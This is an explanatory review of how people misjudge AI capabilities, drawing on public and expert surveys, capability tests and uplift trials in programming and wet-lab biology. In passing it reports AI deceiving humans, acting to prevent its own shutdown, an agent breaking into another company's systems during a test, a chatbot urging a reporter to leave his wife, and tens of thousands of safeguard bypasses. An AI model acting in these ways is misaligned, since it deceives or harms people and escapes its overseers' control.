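# How Reviewers, Regulators and Journalists Misjudge What AI Systems Can Do

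## What it means to overstate or understate an AI system's abilities

Many decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) depend on judging what a particular system can do. Legislators make this judgement when deciding whether to restrict a chatbot, as do hospital managers buying software that reads scans and reporters describing a model released that morning. Few of them test AI systems for a living, and they can err in either direction. Overstating a system's abilities means crediting it with an ability it lacks, or with more of an ability than it has. Understating them means denying or missing an ability it has.

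The same person can both overstate and understate what a system can do, because the abilities of current systems are so uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written for policymakers, calls these abilities "jagged" because systems do very well on hard tests but fail at some basic tasks. One overall verdict is therefore not enough. An accurate account, called a capability profile, covers each task separately and gives the test conditions, the points of comparison and the remaining uncertainty.

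### Capability and three things people mistake for it

Suppose someone has locked themselves out of their own flat and asks a chatbot how to open the door.

An AI system has a capability if a competent person can get it to do the task. Suppose someone locked out of their flat asks a chatbot how to open the door. If a skilled tester can get working instructions from the same model by showing it a photograph of the lock, giving it plenty of time and trying a dozen wordings, then the model has the capability, whatever answer the locked-out person got. The tester's work is called elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, time and repeated attempts to bring out a system's full ability.

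A chatbot that can explain how to pick a lock may usually just recommend a locksmith. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. More capability never hurts performance, but too much or too little of a propensity can. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a choice between a sure $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15), but a system that can do the arithmetic may still miss it by being too timid or too reckless. The researchers wrote deliberately easy questions of this kind so that wrong answers would mostly reflect tendencies. They found that capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone. A reviewer cannot tell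 from a wrong answer whether a lack of capability or a propensity caused it.

A safeguard is a measure that stops a released product from using an ability that the underlying model has. For example, a company selling a chatbot might add a filter that blocks instructions for opening locks. The chatbot would then refuse to help a locked-out tenant, even though the underlying model could still produce the instructions as well as before.

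Uplift is how much better people do a task with the system than with the means they already have. Our tenant has online videos and perhaps a neighbour who is good with tools. If the tenant can open the door in twenty minutes with the videos and in nineteen with the chatbot, the chatbot has a real capability but provides almost no uplift. Researchers measure uplift by comparing a group that has the AI system with a group that has, for example, only the internet. A related term, marginal capability, means what a system adds beyond the tools and models already available.

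Passing a test is stronger evidence about an AI system's abilities than failing one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it. A system that passes has shown that it has the ability, at least under those conditions, but a system that fails may have an ability that the tester didn't bring out. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behaviour found in a safety assessment as a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and says that most risk evaluations therefore tend to underestimate the worst case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that pre-release test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because real work is messier than the test. These findings are compatible because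 the first concerns the worst behaviour a determined search could find and the second concerns ordinary usefulness, but a reviewer who knows only one of them will tend to err in a predictable direction.

### Early warnings about both errors

People have long complained about AI hype. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) is the best-known statement of the opposite complaint. It argued that researchers who study language software had reacted to hype by understating what their own field's systems could do. Part of the evidence was that papers on the weaknesses of language models lagged behind the newest models. Bowman randomly selected ten such papers from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five looked only at BERT, a model from 2018. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model of very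 similar design, scored 96%. Anyone who read the critical papers alongside reports of the latest successes would have been comparing older models with newer ones without knowing it.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that scholars, policymakers and the press tend to assume that AI products work, and go straight to asking whether they are fair or explainable. As counterevidence, they cited 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology did harm, and sorted the causes into a taxonomy that included overstated and misrepresented capabilities. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) later reprinted the taxonomy. They also borrowed the word "criti-hype" for critics who exaggerate what a technology can do in order to warn against it.

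Some of their argument is now out of date. They accepted that floods of realistic machine-written misinformation were a credible threat, but thought the worry rested on exaggerated accounts of what language models could do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists harms from AI-generated media among the risks with robust evidence.

Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, put much of the responsibility for hype on researchers and defined it as any claim about AI that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. By that definition, a claim can be hype without overstating a system's abilities, because the system may be able to do what the speaker claims without evidence. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, observed that both enthusiasts and people who expect AI to destroy humanity overstate what AI systems can do.

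### What reviewers have to go on

These papers are mostly about researchers and vendors. Non-specialist reviewers, who make decisions about AI systems or report on them without expertise in testing them, are one step further from the evidence.

A buyer typically has the vendor's claim about what a system can do. Thais writes that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and that Amazon misrepresented how police could use its facial recognition software. When companies do this, customers, regulators and outside researchers have to check the claims themselves, and they often lack the skills or access to do so.

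An agency official may have a benchmark score (a result on a fixed set of test tasks), often from a document the developer wrote. A legislator usually has a briefing, and even a good briefing goes out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025, so a legislator who opened it in December 2026 was reading about systems at least a year old.

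Reporters often have a demonstration to work from, or produce one themselves. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced messages declaring love for a New York Times reporter and urging him to leave his wife. Sharoff considers it overclaiming to treat that conversation as a sign that such systems were close to manipulating human wills. One conversation, however striking, can't establish how often a system behaves that way, let alone whether it could do so deliberately and effectively.

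### Four slips

Each of these items can be accurate and still mislead, because it covers something narrower than what the reviewer wants to know. Four mistakes in particular lead people to draw broad conclusions from this narrow evidence.

Probably the most familiar error is to infer a broad ability from a narrow test. A buyer might see a chatbot score well on a multiple-choice quiz about locks and conclude that it can open them. Thais describes researchers who report "language understanding" when they have only a high score on a multiple-choice benchmark. The same error produces understatement when the narrow result is bad. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang altered the passages in a reading test to fool software but not people, and the best system they studied fell from 81 points to 39. By 2019 a newer system was scoring 69 on the same altered test, yet, as Bowman shows, papers went on citing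 the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". Test-writers can even choose only questions that a given system gets wrong, in which case its score of zero reflects how they chose the questions.

Academics, at least, often state conclusions about AI in general when their experiments covered particular models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that test language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts do this.

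A second mistake is to confuse the underlying model with the released product. A reporter might ask the app about locks, get a refusal and write that the model can't help burglars. This understates the model's abilities, and it is risky because people get around safeguards. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial systems. An official might instead overstate what the app can do, by learning that the model without the app's safeguards gave full instructions in a laboratory and announcing that the app will do the same.

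Testing a small or restricted version of a system can also understate what AI can do. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine researchers who test GPT-4o mini, a small model, without tools, web search or extended reasoning, and report that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A journalist then writes a headline saying that AI fails at it. They also calculate how small handicaps could compound. If a test captures 90% of the available capability on each of nine settings, and the losses multiply, it captures 0.9 to the ninth power of the whole, or about 39%. At 95% per setting, the figure is 63%. They acknowledge that real settings interact and can make up for one another, so the calculation is an illustration, not a correction factor.

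People can also overstate or understate an AI system's abilities by judging a whole task from one step. Opening a lock is one step in a burglary, but someone still has to know when the owner is out and what to do with the stolen goods. The *Singapore Consensus* cites research in which leading models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop laboratory protocols in virology. A protocol is still far from a weapon, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it remains hard to assess how much material barriers hold back people who want one. Failure at one step is equally weak evidence about the whole task, because a person or another piece of software may be able to do that step. A chatbot can't turn a lock pick, but this hardly matters if the person using it can. Similarly, a model that is poor at long division stops being poor at it once someone connects a calculator.

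The last mistake is to go from "it can do this" to "only it can do this". Library books explain how to open common locks, so a reviewer who treats a chatbot as a unique source of those instructions overstates what it adds. A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake by concluding from the library book that the chatbot adds nothing, although nobody has compared people who had the book with people who had the chatbot. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Those safeguards reflect the lack of a measurement good enough to settle the question, though some readers will take them as proof that the models give such help and others will think they are just for show.

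### What an error rate would require

A mistaken report of what a system can do now is different from a prediction that fails. A forecast about 2030 can fail even though its author described the systems of the day perfectly. In 2018 Microsoft researchers claimed that their translation system had reached parity with professional human translators, and later work found the experiment flawed. Sharoff remarks that the claim looks much more reasonable in 2025, but it was still an overstatement when it was made. Progress can also turn an accurate statement into an understatement, as when someone repeats "no system can do this" two years after it was written. Some statements are hard to classify, such as Elon Musk's 2015 description of self-driving as "almost...a solved problem", which was partly a report and partly a forecast.

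Finding out how often reviewers are wrong would require collecting a sample of their statements and scoring each one against a measurement of the same version of the system, with the same tools and safeguards, at the same date. The sample has to be chosen by a fixed rule, because a collection of known errors doesn't show how many statements were made in total. Raji and colleagues picked their 283 cases out of more than 800 because the technology had failed in them, so the cases are good evidence of the kinds of error that occur, but not of how often they occur. The scorer also has to count overstatements and understatements separately. If 30 statements in 100 overstate and 30 understate, the errors may cancel out in the average even though 60 of the statements are wrong.

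No study of this kind appears to exist for legislators, agency officials, buyers or reporters. Anyone who says that regulators usually exaggerate what AI can do, or usually dismiss it, is relying on anecdotes or on evidence about other people.

The closest study is the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, which covers 18,574 papers and measures how far the tested models lagged behind the best ones then available to the public. But its subjects are academics, and the two caution that a lag does not by itself make a paper's conclusions wrong. They did not rerun the experiments on better models, so they don't know which conclusions would change. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) comes closer to studying rule-makers by checking the AI policies of scientific publishers against a list of mistaken beliefs. It finds that some policies flatly deny that language models can replicate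 "human creative and critical thinking", but it doesn't compare those claims with test results. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found in surveys from 2022 and 2023 that most local policymakers felt inadequately informed about AI, but a person can feel badly informed and still describe a system correctly.

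## Surveys and experiments on what people believe AI can do

Pollsters have checked the public's beliefs about what AI can do against the facts, but nobody has done the same for legislators or reporters. Other researchers have surveyed officials without checking their answers, or run experiments that record what people expect of a system and then measure the result. This evidence is more useful for explaining how people come to misjudge AI than for estimating how often regulators do.

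### Surveys of the public

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, is one of the few surveys that mark answers right or wrong. The firm questioned 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. For each ability on a list, respondents could say that AI already had it, would have it in two or three years, four to nine years, or ten or more years, or would never have it. They could also say they weren't sure. Among respondents, 24% got at least 12 of 16 items right, 61% got between 8 and 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer.

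Many people knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly, and that it can't feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. They did worse on two less desirable abilities, both of which they underestimated. Just under half knew that AI can deceive humans, and even fewer knew that it can act to prevent itself from being shut down.

The overall scores don't show whether people underestimated AI more often than they overestimated it. A person who thinks AI can run a company loses a point, and so does a person who thinks it can't deceive anyone. Of two people who scored 9, one could have overestimated AI and the other underestimated it.

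The pollsters also had to decide which answers were right, and they cited no test or paper for any of the abilities they marked as ones AI already has. This hardly matters for translation. But whether AI "already can" resist being shut down depends on whether the question is about a model in a laboratory set-up or the app on someone's phone, and a respondent thinking of the app could reasonably have said no. No benchmark settles whether a system has genuine emotions. A low score therefore means that someone failed to match the pollsters' list on at least nine of 16 items, which is probably a sign of poor knowledge but doesn't prove it.

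High scorers were more worried about AI. Among them, 79% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, against 48% of low scorers. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents this as people with more knowledge of AI demanding tighter safeguards. That may be right, but someone who already distrusts AI would tend to answer "already can" to the questions about deception and shutdown without any evidence, and would gain two points. The survey therefore can't show whether knowing more about AI makes people worry or whether worried people happen to choose the correct answers.

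People's descriptions of their own knowledge were a poor guide to their scores. Of the high scorers, 45% said they had only a basic understanding of AI. High scorers also used AI about as much as adults in general. A reviewer's daily use of a chatbot therefore isn't good evidence that they know a lot about what AI can do.

An earlier quiz shows how much results can depend on format. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* reports that the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence gave 1,547 US adults 20 true-or-false questions about what AI can do and how people use it. Passing required 12 correct answers, and 16% of the adults passed, compared with about 25% expected from random guessing. Either the respondents held mistaken beliefs, or many of them left questions unanswered. The difference matters because people who know they don't know something can ask.

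Much larger surveys have asked about present abilities without grading the answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had YouGov ask 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 how well AI could perform each of 14 workplace tasks "today" (Anthropic, 2026). For research, 75% said AI was as good as humans or better, and 44% said the same for service and support. Either answer would be hard to mark right or wrong, because "research" covers both finding a phone number and running a clinical trial, and the question didn't say which humans to compare AI with. A capability profile would have to divide such a task into narrower ones before anyone could test it.

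### When people agree about the present and not the future

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared US adults with Anthropic's staff. The researchers polled both groups in August 2026 with mostly the same questions. A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

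Staff were more likely than the public to say that AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (91% versus 39%). Staff also expected, on average, that AI would be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while employed members of the public expected 28%.

The survey suggests that people can describe current AI systems in much the same way and still disagree about the next four years. A disagreement between a legislator and a developer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the legislator hasn't kept up with current systems or that the developer is exaggerating them. Nobody can score either group's forecast until 2030.

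Agreement is weaker evidence that either group is correct. Both could be making the same mistake, and employees may have been thinking of unreleased models while the public was thinking of a free chatbot. The groups also differed in their own reported experience. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. Staff may use better tools, choose more suitable tasks or be more skilled. They may also misjudge how much time they save, as researchers have found when they timed people.

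### What national security officials believe

The best recent survey of officials comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, with support from the Future of Life Institute. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 national security practitioners and experts, collected between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% were working or had worked for the US government, and 17% of that group had experience in Congress, as members, staff or employees of its support agencies.

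The researchers recruited through their own professional networks and respondents' suggestions. They invited 350 people, and roughly a third took part. They acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who already consider AI an important policy issue. More than 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, which makes the group unlike a typical legislative committee.

One result has already been misquoted. A subgroup of 25 people, mostly specialists in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, answered questions about biological weapons. Of those, 33% (about eight people) said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop such weapons, and another 37% said that it will within two or three years. The report's summary adds these together to make 70%. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About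 Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) records that a biosecurity specialist on the panel at the launch event said 70% thought AI *already* did so and 33% thought it would within two to three years, which adds up to 103%. The error more than doubled the share of respondents who held the stronger view.

Even the correct figure doesn't show whether the respondents overstate or understate what AI can do. To decide whether AI "meaningfully increases" the risk, a respondent has to judge what models can explain or design, how much better people do with them than with the internet, how many people would try, and whether those people could get the materials. Two respondents could agree about all of that and still answer differently because one of them thinks a small increase is meaningful, and no test result could show which of them is right. Researchers have run a laboratory trial of AI help for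 novices, but it measured only uplift, which is one part of the risk.

In their written answers, the respondents broadly accepted that AI can design pathogens. Some found this alarming, while others said that growing, storing and spreading a pathogen remained the hard part. The panellist who misquoted the figures remarked that there was more agreement among these respondents than among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. This may be because security officials know something about attackers that biologists don't, or because they are further from the laboratory and so more inclined to judge the whole task by the design step. Counting opinions can't show which explanation is right.

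When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked people in national security what their own community misunderstood about AI, respondents said their colleagues both underestimated and overestimated it. Nearly all agreed that the sector underestimates the pace of progress, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Others complained that officials couldn't separate companies' promotion from technical fact, and that models "fail drastically" in security work. Many blamed a shortage of technical staff, which left the government relying on vendors whose claims it couldn't check. The respondents were describing other people's mistakes and may have flattered themselves by comparison, but they were reporting from inside the agencies.

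The survey closed on 15 July, before OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that one of its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. An official who said in May that AI couldn't do this without human help might have answered differently in August. The survey included a question about which offensive cyber tasks AI agents could currently perform. Scoring those answers against test results from the same weeks would come closer to measuring officials' errors than anything now available.

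### What legislators know

There is less evidence about legislators. *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, collects opinions from people who work with Congress. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff, describes "a dearth of technical talent overall" and says that staff arrive with no direction beyond their boss wanting to do something on AI. Company briefings fill some of the gap, but they tend to suit the company's interests. The article includes no test of what members believe, so it doesn't show whether they tend to overstate or understate what AI can do. A member who learns about AI from a vendor might overestimate it, but a company facing regulation also has reasons to tell Congress that a danger is remote.

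*The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025) tested legislators' knowledge of a subject other than AI, the fiscal impact of policy proposals. It gave them expert research and compared them with a large sample of the public. The legislators' beliefs were inaccurate and biased, and they learned from the research about as well as ordinary people did. But by the time they voted on bills, they appeared to rely on accurate beliefs. The paper attributes this to legislative institutions and processes rather than to any special skill.

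The study was about budgets, so it applies to AI only by analogy. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that legislators' experience of politics would protect them from the public's errors about AI. It also suggests that a legislator's private beliefs may matter less than the information that arrives before a vote. That is less reassuring for AI than for budgets, because members of the US Congress can get cost estimates from the Congressional Budget Office, but in the 1990s Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on technical questions.

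*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) reports 16 interviews with people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, or with researchers who had worked closely with them. The themes included faulty beliefs about what models can do, as well as worries about invented facts and opaque reasoning. One interviewee in law said it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. Such embarrassment could easily lead lawyers to underestimate AI, because those who avoid a tool for fear of what colleagues think will not notice when it improves. Interviewees in all four fields said that people's opinions of AI rose as they used it more. Four of the 16 interviewees came from journalism, far too few to describe reporters in general, and Yu and Talwalkar did not check anyone's beliefs against tests.

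### Generalising from one answer

People's abilities tend to come in a fairly fixed order, so it is sensible to assume that a colleague who can't add two fractions can't check calculus either. The same inference often fails for AI systems, because they can fail at easy tasks and still succeed at harder ones.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan showed participants a question that a language model or a person had answered rightly or wrongly, and asked whether the same model or person would get another question right. They collected about 19,000 of these judgements, covering 79 tasks from two standard benchmarks, and could use them to predict how seeing one answer would change people's expectations about another. They call this pattern the human generalization function.

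They then considered what would happen if people gave a model only the questions they expected it to answer correctly. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose for them. People stop trusting a weak model after it makes obvious mistakes, but a strong model gives enough impressive answers that they overestimate it and give it questions it can't answer. The same kind of inference leads people to underestimate a model when the first answer they see is bad.

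*Human Learning about AI* (2024) tests the hypothesis that people judge an AI system by the features of a task that matter for humans, above all how hard a human would find it. Laboratory experiments using mathematics problems from TIMSS, an international test for schoolchildren, found strong evidence that people do judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans. According to an early abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), people infer too much from AI's failures on tasks humans find easy and from its successes on tasks humans find hard. An official who watches a model miscount the letters in a word may therefore wrongly dismiss its legal analysis, and another who has read that it solved an olympiad problem may trust it to fill in a form.

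The researchers also ran a field experiment with an AI system that gave parenting advice. Users judged the system partly by how closely its wording resembled what a human would have said, and drew strong conclusions from answers that were equally uninformative about its quality. This is a problem for anyone who evaluates a chatbot by trying a few questions, because an odd-sounding answer and a natural-sounding one can be equally good or equally poor evidence, yet the reviewer will still feel that one of them revealed something.

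In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed participants language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the models' actual accuracy and with the confidence implied by the probabilities the models assigned to their answers.

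People overestimated how often the models' answers were right when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people estimated accuracy better and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment is evidence that people overestimate what AI can do. It also shows that a product's phrasing can cause this error, so a reviewer might rate two products differently even if they use the same model.

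### Misjudging the time saved

People can know what a system can do and still misjudge how much it helps them. A well-known example comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to work on large software projects with which they had, on average, about five years' experience. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether the programmer could use AI.

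Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their completion time by 24%. Afterward, they believed the reduction had been 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Among outside specialists, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The subjects were skilled at the work and had just done it, but they still got the direction of the effect wrong. Random assignment of tasks makes it hard to argue that they had saved the harder ones for AI. But the sample was narrow, with 16 people working on familiar projects, and the plausible slowdown ranged from 2% to 39%. The trial is evidence that people overstate uplift, but not that the models lacked programming ability. A programmer who already knows a project has less to gain from a capable assistant than someone new to it.

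Anyone who still cites the 19% slowdown as a fact about AI and programming risks underestimating how much AI helps programmers. METR began a follow-up with newer tools in late 2025 and published early results in February 2026. It estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers who had taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for new recruits. The uncertainty range for both estimates included a small slowdown. Many programmers kept certain tasks out of the experiment because they no longer wanted to do them without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the estimates understated the speed-up. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than in early 2025, but considered its data too weak to say how much.

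*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overestimate on much simpler work. Its three studies had 2,691 participants and used 24 tasks that a person could do in under five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or, among the harder ones, naming five Olympic medallists. The AI system was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, already an old model by then.

For the central comparison, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI, and 1,001 people did the tasks, having been randomly assigned to one method or the other. Yu and colleagues say that there is a speedup illusion when

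predicted time alone − predicted time with AI > actual time alone − actual time with AI.

On average, people predicted that the tasks would take 99.0 seconds alone and 43.3 seconds with AI, a saving of 55.7 seconds. The tasks actually took 93.7 seconds alone and 86.2 seconds with AI, a saving of 7.5 seconds, which was too small for the researchers to rule out chance. People were about right about how long they would need alone. Nearly all of the error came from their predictions for working with AI, where the tasks took twice as long as they expected.

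AI made people slower on the easy tasks, which took 70.2 seconds with it and 60.2 without. The chatbot had no trouble with the sums, but writing a prompt took an average of 48.7 seconds across all the tasks, and waiting for and reading the response took most of the remaining time. Participants seem to have considered the chatbot's speed but overlooked the time they would spend using it. They made no comparable mistake about human help. When asked to imagine a highly intelligent human helper, they predicted saving only about 11 seconds.

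Participants in this experiment overstated how much AI helped, as METR's programmers had, and again the model's ability wasn't in doubt. The size of the effect calls for caution, because the AI group had to send at least one prompt even for tasks they would normally have done in their heads, and participants had little reason to hurry. A buyer choosing software for a hospital has more at stake and needs it for harder tasks. Still, a buyer could easily make the same error when watching a vendor's demonstration, which shows how fast the software answers but not how long staff will spend asking questions and checking the answers.

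Using the system didn't correct the illusion. In another of the studies, 592 people did two tasks with AI, two without it, or none, and then chose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who started with AI chose it again 44.5% of the time, against 27.7% for those who started by working alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although it was faster on these tasks. The researchers measured this effect within a single session, so it may not last, and some of it may be habit.

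Lobentanzer (2026) reviewed research on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, and reports systematic gaps between the productivity gains people expect before deployment and the outcomes afterwards. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* uses US Census Bureau surveys from 2023 to 2026 to compare businesses' forecasts of their own AI use with their later use. Adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to their forecasts.

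These businesses got better at predicting whether they would use AI, but that doesn't mean they now judge its abilities well. They could also check their predictions more easily than METR's programmers could, by looking back after six months to see whether they had adopted the software. A programmer who finishes a task with AI doesn't find out how long the task would have taken without it, and so can go on believing indefinitely that AI saved time.

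## Specialists' forecasts checked against results

Unlike those programmers, someone who predicts a test score or a trial's outcome finds out whether they were right when the result comes in. Researchers have twice collected such predictions from specialists in biology, who were wrong both times, in opposite directions. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to match leading virologists on a written test, and to help beginners in a laboratory much more than it did.

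The participants in the two surveys were biologists, biosecurity researchers and people with a record of accurate forecasting. Regulators might ask such people for advice, but neither survey set out to question regulators themselves.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of practical questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Each question comes with a list of statements, and test-takers must pick out all the true ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with four to ten statements per question. Guessing is nearly useless, because even four statements allow 16 possible answers. Expert virologists averaged 22.2%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to anything except language models and colleagues.

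In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported predictions from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Most participants predicted that AI would first outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) after 2030. By April 2025 the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had found that OpenAI's o3 model could match the top virologists.

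The institute put this result under the heading "Experts are underestimating current LLM capabilities". But it also said that models reached some of the capabilities in the months after the survey, which would make this a bad forecast of the near future but not necessarily an underestimate of the models available at the time. The participants also could not have looked up the score that AI had to beat, because the researchers measured the human baseline only after they had seen the forecasts, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the study. Still, anyone who puts a threshold more than five years away when it is only months away has probably underestimated existing models too.

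Participants also estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the VCT. Nobody can check these estimates against results, but the fivefold increase shows how much the experts thought a high test score would matter outside the test. In a separate scenario, where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their safeguards against attempts to get round them and the law required companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders.

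### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that answers a virologist's questions is also much use to a beginner in the laboratory. The 153 participants had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, half of them from biological subjects. They worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

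The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They had the models' safety filters switched off, so the trial measured help from the models rather than from the products the public gets. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

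Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial because together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive over several generations, join pieces of DNA into rings called plasmids, and get cells to produce a virus that can't reproduce by itself. The other two tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid accurately and measuring the quantity of RNA in a sample. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

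The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Five people did so with the internet alone and four with AI. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the share of people who succeeded at each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
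| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

There were so few successes that two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers calculated afterwards that a trial with this few successes had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

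Other measures favoured AI slightly. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them got through 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group grew cells successfully, against 62.5% of the others. This difference was statistically significant, but it was one of many comparisons. The researchers devised the pooled estimate after seeing how few people had finished.

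Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. METR's programmers kept believing that AI had saved them time, but these novices got frequent feedback from failed experiments.

The trial covers only models from mid-2025, and only part of what making a virus would involve. The organisers supplied the materials and equipment, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. Luca Righetti, one of the researchers, wrote for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out during the trial. He also said that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect, since people may take months to learn to use a model well.

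### What specialists predicted

Before anyone knew the results of a study of wet-lab skills, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) and 17 virologists to predict its main finding. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a 12% success rate with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%.

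If 27% of the AI group had succeeded, that would have been about 21 people, but only four did. Even the success rate forecast for the internet group was as high as the share of that group that managed virus production, just one of the three core tasks.

Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the biosecurity experts fell in between. The groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant, though the order held in most of Parry and colleagues' checks. At least, knowing a lot about virology didn't seem to make the forecasts more accurate.

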